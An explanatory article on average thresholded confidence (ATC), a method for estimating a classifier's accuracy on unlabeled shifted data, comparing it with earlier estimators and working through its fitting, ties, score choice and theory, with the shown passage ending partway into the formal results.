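# Average thresholded confidence: predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data

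## Estimating accuracy without labels before 2022

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumor" or "no tumor" for a tissue sample. Developers usually measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labeled examples kept out of training. The result applies to more data of the same kind, but accuracy tends to fall on other kinds of data, and developers can't measure the drop directly without labels. ATC estimates the new accuracy as the share of predictions on the new data whose probability is above a threshold, which is set using the original labeled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues) introduced the method in January 2022.

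By 2022, researchers had proposed several ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. Five are relevant here because ATC is an alternative to them, and the idea of a threshold appeared in the same paper as one of them.

### One classifier, two hospitals

The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) includes a task called Camelyon17-WILDS, in which a classifier looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a microscope slide, and the label records whether the central part contains tumor tissue. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Half the patches in each set show tumor tissue.

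The standard network in *WILDS* averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a new hospital. Since guessing would score 50%, the network lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it on different machines, and *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) identifies both as the variation that this dataset captures. Part of such a gap can also arise because the new slides are harder for any model. The new hospital needs to know that accuracy is 70.3% more than it needs to know the cause of the drop.

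Computing that number required pathologists' annotations of the new hospital's slides. A hospital that has just acquired the classifier has slides but no annotations. If it relies on the 93.2% from the training hospitals, it will overestimate its accuracy by about 23 points. It can't safely use the published 70.3% either, because accuracy at the new hospital varied between training runs of the same network with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The problem is to estimate the true accuracy as closely as possible from the classifier and a large set of unlabeled patches.

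### Source, target and two kinds of shift

Developers train and validate a model on labeled data from one distribution, the source. Users then apply it to unlabeled data from a new distribution, the target. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, whether in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. An estimator of target accuracy may use the trained model, held-out labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs.

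Two idealized kinds of shift are common. Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are probabilities under source and target, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its label. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays fixed, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$, and only the distribution of inputs changes. This happens, for example, when a clinic starts to see older patients but any given scan is as likely to indicate disease as before. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed, $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$, and the proportions of the classes change.

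Chest X-rays show how large the second kind of change can be. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. A neural network could also identify the hospital system from the image alone for 99.95% of the NIH radiographs and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones, so images within each class must have differed between hospitals, and this was not pure label shift. Real shifts usually mix the two kinds and add changes that belong to neither. Assuming that a shift is purely one kind determines the target accuracy where the assumption holds, but no method can be right on every shift without some assumption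 of this sort.

### Confidence, calibration and estimation error

A neural classifier first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$f_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_l}}.$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that largest probability, $\max_j f_j(x)$, is its confidence.

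A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. On any distribution where a model is calibrated, its mean confidence therefore equals its accuracy. But a model calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. Zech and colleagues compared predicted with observed pneumonia across hospital systems and found calibration slopes from 0.047 to 10.4, whereas a calibrated model would have a slope of 1.

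The usual way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Garg and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues. It divides all of a model's logits by a single number $T$, fitted on source validation data. For example, a two-class model with logits 2 and 0 has a confidence of 0.88. With $T = 2$, the logits become 1 and 0 and the confidence drops to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy do not change. Because the fit uses source labels, it improves calibration on the source but is not guaranteed to improve it on the target.

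Researchers test an estimator on target datasets whose labels they have but hide from it. They measure estimation error as the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy across these datasets. For example, if an estimator gives 75% on a dataset where the true accuracy is 70%, and 58% on another where it is 61%, its MAE is 4 points.

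### Five estimators

The simplest estimate follows directly from the definition of calibration. Average confidence (AC) is the mean confidence over the $m$ target inputs, taken as the accuracy:

$$\mathrm{AC}_T = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j f_j(x_i).$$

Average confidence (AC) is exact if the model is calibrated on the target, but models are mostly overconfident under shift. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) explains why AC tends to overestimate accuracy. The error AC implies for an input is one minus the top probability, which is the distance from the model's probabilities to the label it predicted. Every other label is at least as far away, so AC's estimated error is the smallest average distance that any set of true labels could give.

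Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested twelve kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, on several related image sets. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave a mean error of 23 points, compared with 9.2 points for AC. AC's error was under 5 points on some of the sets of ordinary photographs, but much larger on sketches and artistic renditions.

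The same paper proposed the difference of confidences (DoC). Instead of reading accuracy off the target confidence, DoC starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{DoC} = \mathrm{Acc}_S - (\mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{AC}_T).$$

Suppose a model has source accuracy 90%, mean source confidence 95% and mean target confidence 85%. AC gives 85%. DoC gives 80%, since it has noticed that this model runs 5 points too confident. Rearranging the formula shows what it assumes: DoC is the target's average confidence minus the overconfidence measured on the source, so it is exact when the model is equally overconfident in both places. It also follows that once temperature scaling has made mean confidence equal accuracy on the source, DoC and AC coincide. (The ATC paper introduces both formulas as estimates of error, which is a slip. Mean confidence estimates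 accuracy.)

Guillory and colleagues measured a mean error of 7.2 points for this plain version, DoC-Feat. They reduced it to 5.0 points by fitting a regression from the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy, using artificially corrupted images with known labels. Both versions did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected to make ImageNet classifiers fail. Accuracy there was 87 points lower on average. AC's estimates were off by 47.6 points, DoC-Feat's by about as much, and the regression variant's by 38.9. The fall in confidence is a poor guide to the fall in accuracy when confidence barely changes but accuracy drops sharply.

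Disagreement needs no probabilities at all. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. They then counted how often the two copies, $h$ and $h'$, gave different answers on unlabeled data. The accuracy estimate is

$$1 - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h'(x_i)],$$

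where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. There is no obvious reason for this to work. Two networks that each err on a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs could disagree on anything from none of them to $2\epsilon$. Yet on standard image datasets without shift the true error typically came to between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

The disagreement rate matches the error rate because the ensemble of possible training runs is calibrated. On images that 80% of runs label "cat" and 20% label "dog", two runs picked at random disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats, so a random run errs with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.

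The method requires calibration on the target, which only target labels can confirm. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, therefore call it circular. They also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, so the estimate is less reliable when disagreement is high, which is when users most need it. Jiang and colleagues had themselves seen exceptions under shift. With pre-trained networks on PACS, a benchmark of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, the equality held roughly for most pairs of source and target, but it failed from photos to cartoons and between photos and sketches in both directions. The method also doubles the compute needed for training.

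Importance reweighting comes from statistics and goes back to the labeled source examples. If some kind of input is three times as common in the target as in the source, each source example of that kind should count three times:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad w_i = p_T(x_i)/p_S(x_i),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction for the $i$-th of $n$ source examples. This is correct under covariate shift, if the source covers every input that can occur in the target. Under label shift the weight becomes $p_T(y_i)/p_S(y_i)$. With the pneumonia rates above, a move from Mount Sinai to the NIH would shrink the weight of each pneumonia case to about 0.035 and raise that of every other radiograph to about 1.5.

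*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with the covariate version. It misses errors on target inputs unlike anything in the source, because those inputs never enter the sum. The ratio $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is also very hard to estimate for high-dimensional inputs such as images. One common technique trains a second classifier to tell source from target and converts its output into weights. This can fail in the X-ray case, because if the classifier can recognize the hospital almost without error, nearly every source image gets a weight close to zero.

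Mandoline compares source and target data only on properties that the user picks by writing "slicing functions", small yes-or-no tests such as whether a review contains the word "not" or whether an X-ray shows a patient with a chest drain. It then weights the source examples using only the answers. When the slicing functions captured the shift completely, this cut estimation error by up to a factor of three compared with standard reweighting. But the user must know in advance how the target differs, and someone who has just received slides from an unfamiliar laboratory may not. If a relevant property changes and no slicing function covers it, the estimate is biased.

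The last of the five learns the link between shift and accuracy from examples. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, took one labeled set of images and made thousands of altered copies of it. They replaced the backgrounds and applied random combinations of changes such as rotation, brightness and sharpness. The copies keep their labels, so the classifier's accuracy on each is known. For each copy they computed the Fréchet distance to the training set,

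$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_S - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma)^{1/2}\right),$$

which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features that the classifier extracts from the two sets. Distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91, strong enough to fit a line $\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = w_1 \mathrm{FD} + w_0$ and apply it to a real unlabeled dataset. A second version fed the distance, the means and a summary of the covariances to a small neural network.

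A dataset can be far from the training data and still be easy to classify. The Caltech image collection has plain backgrounds, which make its images easy to classify but also set them apart from the cluttered training photographs. The line predicted an accuracy of 79.8%, while the true accuracy was 93.4%. The neural network's prediction was closer, at 89.4%. Both methods need synthetic alterations that resemble the real target data, and Guillory and colleagues found that this requirement is hard to meet. In their tests, a regression on Fréchet distance tied for best when it was trained on some artificial corruptions and tested on others, with an error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, it did worse than AC, which requires no fitting.

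### Two roots of the threshold

AC and DoC average confidences, so inflated confidences directly affect the estimate. Some earlier work had used confidence only to rank predictions. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether the largest softmax probability could identify wrong answers and inputs from outside the training distribution.

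The confidence scores were misleading if taken at face value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the network's wrong answers had a mean confidence of 80%. A classifier of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on pure random noise. But correct answers tended to have even higher confidence. A randomly chosen correct CIFAR-10 prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For photographs of scenes that belonged to none of the ten classes, the corresponding figure was 95%. The separation was weaker in some other tests. For typeset letters shown to the digit classifier, the figure was 85%, and the classifier's mean confidence on those letters was 92%.

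Low confidence thus became a standard sign of unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still calls its method a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". A cut-off is attractive for accuracy estimation because it uses only the order of the confidences. If a model's confidences are all too high, a higher cut-off can compensate.

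Deng and Zheng took the step from single inputs to whole datasets, almost in passing. Before presenting their regressions they described what they called an intuitive solution: consider a prediction correct if its confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and report the share of such predictions as the accuracy,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_j f_j(x_i) > \tau\right].$$

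They set $\tau$ by hand to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and tried each value on two classifiers. One was trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on house numbers (SVHN) and digits from another collection (USPS). The other was trained to sort photographs into twelve classes and tested on images from three other collections. The table gives the estimates in percent. The error is the root mean squared error, which is similar to the MAE but gives more weight to large misses.

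| | True accuracy | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Linear regression | Neural network regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS | 64.1 | 43.6 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Error, digits | – | 18.1 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 87.7 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
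| ImageNet | 88.8 | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Error, photographs | – | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.0 |

On photographs, counting the predictions with confidence above 0.7 estimated accuracy better than both regressions, without the thousands of synthetic datasets they used. On digits, the count was very inaccurate at every threshold tested. Its estimates there were all too low, so a better threshold for the digit classifier would have to be below 0.7, while the best thresholds for photographs are close to 0.7 or slightly above it. Although there are only five datasets, they are enough to show that no single threshold suits every classifier.

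Deng and Zheng argued that one cannot pick the best threshold because the target has no labels and keeps changing. They preferred their regressions because these need no threshold, but added that it would be interesting to address this drawback of thresholding. Garg and colleagues addressed it by fitting the threshold to each classifier on labeled source data.

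## How the threshold is fitted and applied

To fit ATC's threshold, Garg and colleagues take only one number from the source labels, the model's accuracy.

### The two equations

Let $s(f(x))$ be a score that is higher when the model is more confident about input $x$. The simplest choice is the confidence itself. ATC looks for the threshold $t$ at which the share of source inputs scoring below $t$ equals the model's error rate on the source:

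$$\Pr_{x \sim S}\left[s(f(x)) < t\right] = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim S}\left[\arg\max_j f_j(x) \neq y\right].$$

The estimated error on the target is the share of target inputs that score below the same $t$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_T = \Pr_{x \sim T}\left[s(f(x)) < t\right].$$

The estimated accuracy is one minus this, the share of target inputs at or above the threshold.

With finite data the procedure has four steps:

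1. Run the model on $n$ labeled source examples and record each score.
2. Count the wrong predictions, $E$.
3. Sort the examples by score and place $t$ just above the $E$ lowest.
4. Run the model on the unlabeled target examples and report the share that score above $t$.

The README of the official code shows how to fit and apply the threshold in a few lines of Python. The inputs are the source labels and the model's probabilities on the source and target data. Unlike the disagreement method, ATC doesn't need a second network. It also doesn't need synthetic datasets or slicing functions.

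The source examples must come from outside the training set. A network that has memorized its training examples makes almost no errors on them, so a threshold fitted there would lie near the lowest score. The estimate would then be close to 100% on almost any target.

### A calculation with ten examples

Suppose a two-class model gives these confidences on ten source and ten target examples. Each set is sorted separately from high to low, so examples in the same row are unrelated.

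| Source confidence | Source prediction | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.91 |
| 0.92 | wrong | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.57 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 0.51 |

Seven of the ten source predictions are correct, so the threshold must leave three source examples below it. A threshold of 0.75 does this. Five of the ten target examples score above 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%.

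Averaging the confidences gives higher estimates. AC's estimate is the mean target confidence, 76.1%. The mean source confidence is 82.3%, which is 6.2 points higher, so DoC subtracts 6.2 points from the source accuracy of 70% to get 63.8%.

ATC falls much further than AC because it depends only on how many scores are above the threshold. Seven source examples score above 0.75 but only five target examples do, and each example counts for ten points. A change in score that doesn't cross the threshold has no effect on ATC. If the target example at 0.98 dropped to 0.80, AC would fall by 1.8 points and ATC would stay at 50%. If the example at 0.78 dropped to 0.74, AC would fall by 0.4 points and ATC by ten. How much a shift changes ATC therefore depends on how many examples have scores near the threshold.

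Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, treat ATC, DoC and temperature scaling as members of one family. Each introduces an adjustable number, sets it so that the estimate matches the accuracy on source validation data, and then applies it unchanged to new data. In the example, DoC's number is the 12.3 points by which mean source confidence exceeds accuracy. For temperature scaling it is a temperature of about 2.2, which brings the mean source confidence down to 70% and the mean target confidence to 65.4%. (Temperature scaling usually fits the probabilities to the labels instead of matching the mean.)

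All three methods match the source accuracy exactly by construction, so we can't use it to choose between their target estimates of 63.8%, 65.4% and 50%. The methods differ in what they assume will stay the same when the data change.

### Small samples and ties

Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 leaves three source examples below it. Two target examples, at 0.72 and 0.78, fall in this gap, so the choice of threshold within it changes the predicted accuracy. With thousands of source examples, such gaps are usually tiny.

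In practice, users minimize the difference between the two sides of the fitting equation. For example, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes choosing the threshold so that the share of validation examples below it is as close as possible to the validation error rate. Several thresholds may fit equally well, and this criterion doesn't determine which to use. In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) restrict the search to the scores of the source examples. The ATC code, in a copy held by a repository at Italy's National Research Council (CNR), does the same, but the two rules pick scores on opposite sides of the gap.

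| Rule | Threshold | Source examples counted as right | Target estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 0.75 | 7 of 10 | 50% |
| Source score with the smallest mismatch (Maaz and colleagues) | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 40% |
| ATC code (copy at CNR) | 0.70 | 8 of 10 | 60% |

The code goes through the source examples from the lowest score to the highest, counting the errors it has not yet reached and the correct predictions it has already passed. It selects the score at which the two counts are closest. Each step either lowers the first count by one or raises the second by one, so after $k$ steps the counts differ by $|E - k|$, where $E$ is the total number of errors on the source examples. The loop therefore always selects the $E$-th lowest score, and the labels affect the threshold only through $E$.

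The code then counts every example whose score is at or above the threshold, including the one that supplied the threshold, so it counts eight source examples as right when seven are. If all scores are different, the excess is always one example, or 0.02 percentage points with 5,000 source examples. Li and colleagues avoid this excess by counting only scores strictly above the threshold.

If the model makes no errors on the source data, the code leaves the threshold at its starting value of zero. Every target prediction then counts as right if the score is confidence, but nearly every one counts as wrong if the score is negative entropy, which is never above zero.

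Ties can cause larger errors. Garg and colleagues note that the fit is exact only if the source examples all have different scores. Suppose a model can output only three confidences, as a small decision tree might. Of 100 source examples, 70 have confidence 0.9, 20 have 0.75 and 10 have 0.6, and the accuracy is 80%. The threshold should therefore leave 20 examples below it, but it can leave only 0, 10, 30 or 100. The closest estimates are 90% and 70%, both off by ten points even on the source data. The code would select 0.75 and report 90%. It would also report a mismatch of zero, because it steps through tied examples one at a time.

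Neural networks rarely produce tied confidences in the middle of the range, but they can produce them at the top. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit exceeds all the others by more than about 17. These ties affect ATC only if the threshold has to fall among them, as it would for a model that is extremely confident and often wrong.

The accuracy estimate has sampling noise even when the threshold is well placed. If half of all target inputs score above the threshold, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of 16 points, compared with 0.5 points in a sample of 10,000. The measured source accuracy also has sampling noise, which affects where the threshold is set.

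### Confident errors and unconfident successes

The accuracy of ATC's estimate depends on two kinds of prediction. A confident error is a wrong prediction at or above the threshold, which ATC counts as right. An unconfident success is a right prediction below the threshold, which ATC counts as wrong.

The estimated accuracy is the share of predictions at or above the threshold, whether right or wrong:

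$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = \Pr[\text{right},\, s \geq t] + \Pr[\text{wrong},\, s \geq t].$$

The true accuracy is the share of right predictions, wherever they score:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \Pr[\text{right},\, s \geq t] + \Pr[\text{right},\, s < t].$$

Right predictions at or above the threshold appear in both lines, so they cancel when one subtracts the second line from the first:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} - \mathrm{Acc} = \underbrace{\Pr[\text{wrong},\, s \geq t]}_{\text{confident errors}} - \underbrace{\Pr[\text{right},\, s < t]}_{\text{unconfident successes}}.$$

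This identity holds for every model, score, threshold and dataset. Fitting the threshold on the source makes the left side zero, so confident errors and unconfident successes are equally common there. The example has one of each, the wrong prediction at 0.92 and the right one at 0.60. Garg and colleagues describe this balance in an appendix to their paper. ATC is exact on the target when the two are equally common there too, but the procedure cannot check whether they are.

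Five of the ten target predictions lie above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. The target examples have no labels, but we can consider how close this estimate would be to the true accuracy under different possible labels.

| Right above the threshold | Right below | Confident errors | Unconfident successes | True accuracy | ATC's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
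| 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 | 0 | 30% | +20 points |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 2 | 70% | −20 points |

ATC can estimate accuracy correctly without identifying which predictions are wrong, as long as it gets the number of errors right. If three of the ten predictions are confident errors and three are unconfident successes, six fall on the wrong side of the threshold, but the estimate is still exact because the two kinds of mistake cancel. With two confident errors and no unconfident successes, only two predictions fall on the wrong side, yet the estimate is 20 points too high.

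This makes ATC less demanding than selective classification, another common use of a confidence threshold. A selective classifier answers only when its score is high enough and otherwise abstains, for example by passing a scan to a doctor. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If the ideal classifier had an overall accuracy of 70% and answered 70% of inputs, all its answers would be right. The model in the example, answering the seven source inputs above 0.75, would get one wrong, which puts it 14 points below the ideal. A selective classifier would give that wrong answer to a user, whereas in ATC's estimate the right prediction at 0.60 offsets it.

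The score must still be related to correctness. If it were a random number unrelated to the input, ATC could still fit a threshold to it. With a source accuracy of 70%, 70% of source examples would score above the threshold. Wrong predictions above the threshold would make up 21% of all predictions (70% of the 30% that are wrong), and correct predictions below it would also make up 21% (30% of the 70% that are right), so the two would cancel out. If accuracy fell to 50% on the target, the distribution of scores would not change, and ATC would still estimate 70%. Wrong predictions above the threshold would rise to 35% and correct predictions below it would fall to 15%, and the difference between them is the 20-point error in the estimate.

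Maaz and colleagues point out that Garg and colleagues do not justify requiring the score to measure confidence, but they leave the question open. The random score example gives part of the reason. Fitting the threshold balances the two kinds of mistake on the source for any score, but they stay balanced on the target only if the scores fall when the accuracy falls.

They must also fall by enough. In the example, six of the seven right source predictions score above the threshold, and so does one of the three wrong ones. Suppose the target accuracy is 50% and these two proportions stay the same. Then the share above the threshold is

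$$0.5 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.595,$$

and ATC overestimates the accuracy by 9.5 points. It would have noticed about half of the 20-point drop. For ATC to be exact here, it isn't enough that a larger share of predictions is wrong and that wrong predictions tend to have lower scores. Scores must also fall among the right predictions, the wrong ones or both. A shift that makes inputs blurrier or less typical may well do this, since it can lower the model's confidence even on inputs it still gets right. A shift that swaps easy inputs for hard ones of a familiar kind may not.

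### Only the order of the scores matters

Garg and colleagues tested two scores. One is the confidence. The other is negative entropy,

$$s(f(x)) = \sum_j f_j(x) \log f_j(x),$$

which uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class. Its lowest value, $-\log k$ for $k$ classes, occurs when all classes are equally likely.

The two scores have different scales, but the scale is irrelevant to ATC. Maaz and colleagues proved this as their Ordering Lemma: if two scores rank all possible probability vectors in the same order, ATC gives the same estimate with either. The proof follows the steps of the method. The fit places the threshold at the score of some source example. How many source examples lie below a given example depends only on the order, so both scores lead to the same example. A target example then falls below the threshold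 if it ranks below that source example, and this too is the same under both scores. (Someone who places the threshold halfway between two source scores gets a slightly different halfway point on each scale, so the lemma applies to thresholds placed at a source score.)

ATC therefore gives the same accuracy estimate if we apply the same order-preserving function, such as the square root or the logarithm, to both the source and target confidences.

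With two classes, the choice of score makes no difference. Every probability vector has the form $(a, 1-a)$, where $a$ is the larger probability, and any sensible measure of confidence rises with $a$. Maaz and colleagues proved this for six scores: confidence, negative entropy, the Euclidean length of the probability vector and three measures of its distance from the uniform vector. In the ten-example calculation, a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a negative entropy of −0.56. The same five target examples lie above this value, so the estimate is again 50%. Garg and colleagues had already noted the agreement, and they report one ATC result for both confidence and negative entropy on CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not.

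With three or more classes, the scores can rank predictions differently. Confidence is higher for $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ than for $(0.55, 0.45, 0)$, at 0.60 versus 0.55, but negative entropy is lower, at −0.95 versus −0.69, because the second vector gives one class zero probability. Which ranking is better depends on the model's typical mistakes. The second vector should score lower if the model usually confuses two similar classes, and the first should score lower if the mistakes mostly come from inputs that resemble no class in particular.

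Only two of the six scores, the Euclidean length of the probability vector and its Euclidean distance from the uniform vector, agree for any number of classes. Their squares always differ by $1/k$.

### Temperature and the order of examples

Garg and colleagues fit the temperature on the same source validation data as the threshold, so temperature scaling needs no extra labels. It affects ATC only if it changes the order of the examples by score.

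With two classes it cannot. If the larger logit exceeds the smaller by $d$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}},$$

and a larger $d$ gives a higher confidence at every temperature. In the ten-example calculation, a temperature of 2.2 reduces AC's estimate from 76.1% to 65.4%. It also moves the ATC threshold from 0.75 to 0.62, and the same five target examples lie above it.

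With three classes the order can reverse:

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5, −5) | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| (3, 1.6, 1.6) | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With logits (3, 2.5, −5), the top class has one close competitor and one distant one, while with (3, 1.6, 1.6) it has two at a moderate distance. Raising the temperature brings all the classes closer together, so the two moderate competitors jointly take a lot of probability, while the class at −5 still takes very little. At very low temperatures, the top class's probability is higher in the second example because the gap between the top logit and the runner-up is larger (1.4 versus 0.5). At very high temperatures, the order depends instead on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, so the probability is higher in the first example (2.8 versus 0.9).

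Changing the temperature can move an image from the highest confidence in a set to the lowest. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), a study of networks that can stop computing early once they are confident enough, gives an example with three images and four classes. At temperature 1, the three confidences are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38. For the image at 0.40, the other three classes have probability 0.20 each. This image has the highest confidence of the three at temperature 0.3 (0.77) and the lowest at temperature 3 (0.296).

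A reversal affects ATC only when it changes which examples lie above the threshold, so many reversals have no effect, and others cancel out. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration in their experiments but did not improve how well confidence ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. Only calibration methods that also used the model's internal features improved the ranking appreciably. Those methods could change an ATC estimate substantially, for better or worse, because a better ranking on the source does not guarantee balance on the target.

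### Tests of six scores on text

Since theory does not single out a score for three or more classes, Maaz and colleagues compared all six experimentally. They used three collections of short texts: Emotion (tweets in six emotional categories), TweetEval (tweets labeled with one of 20 emojis), and Banking77 (bank customers' questions in 77 categories). To vary the number of classes, they kept the first two classes of a collection, then the first three, and so on up to the full set. For each number of classes, they trained a new classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model.

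They then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from each validation set. A bootstrap sample has as many examples as the original set, drawn at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Refitting the threshold on each sample shows how much the estimate depends on which source examples are available. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for two of the scores and for DoC.

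| Dataset and number of classes | ATC, confidence | ATC, negative entropy | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| Emotion, 6 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 2.97 |
| TweetEval, 20 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 3.67 |
| Banking77, 2 | 11.02 | 11.02 | 36.19 |
| Banking77, 24 | 16.40 | 17.32 | 15.14 |
| Banking77, 77 | 1.86 | 4.12 | 6.00 |

All six scores gave identical results with two classes, as the proof requires. With more classes, the differences were mostly small, tenths of a point according to Maaz and colleagues, but some were larger. On the full Banking77 collection, confidence had less than half the error of negative entropy. With 11 Banking77 classes, confidence was off by 12.3 points and one of the distance measures by 5.3. No score was best throughout. Confidence had the lowest error in 39 of the 75 Banking77 comparisons with more than two classes, 7 of the 18 on TweetEval, and none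 of the four on Emotion.

Most of these differences were statistically significant on TweetEval and Banking77, but that means little here. The Banking77 analysis alone had 532,000 data points, because each classifier contributed 1,000 resamples for each of seven methods, and a test can detect trivial differences with that many points. The comparisons also overlap, since the 25-class task contains every class in the 24-class task. Maaz and colleagues recommend confidence, mainly because it is the fastest to compute.

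DoC had the lowest error in 8 of the 75 Banking77 comparisons and in none on the other two collections. This is weaker evidence for ATC than it looks, because Maaz and colleagues used a version of DoC that fits a regression on validation data, and they tested all the methods on the collections' ordinary test sets, with no deliberate shift. Plain DoC usually stays close to the source accuracy when the test data resemble the source, so the regression probably caused DoC's average error of 36 points with two Banking77 classes. The experiments measure how stable the estimates are when source examples are scarce. They don't show which method follows a real drop in accuracy more closely.

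## When the estimate is provably right, and when it cannot be

ATC's estimate is exact when confident errors and unconfident successes are equally common in the target data. This depends on the target labels, so any proof that ATC works must assume something about how the target differs from the source. Garg and colleagues prove that every estimator needs such an assumption to work for all classifiers, and that ATC is right for one particular kind of shift.

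### Why unlabeled data are not enough

Proposition 1 in the paper assumes that the source distribution of inputs and labels and the distribution of target inputs are known exactly, but the target labels are not. Even with no sampling noise, an estimator can determine the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if the available information allows only one $p_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a target input.

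One direction is easy. If only one $p_T(y \mid x)$ is possible, the accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the average probability that its answer is right:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\left[p_T(f(x) \mid x)\right].$$

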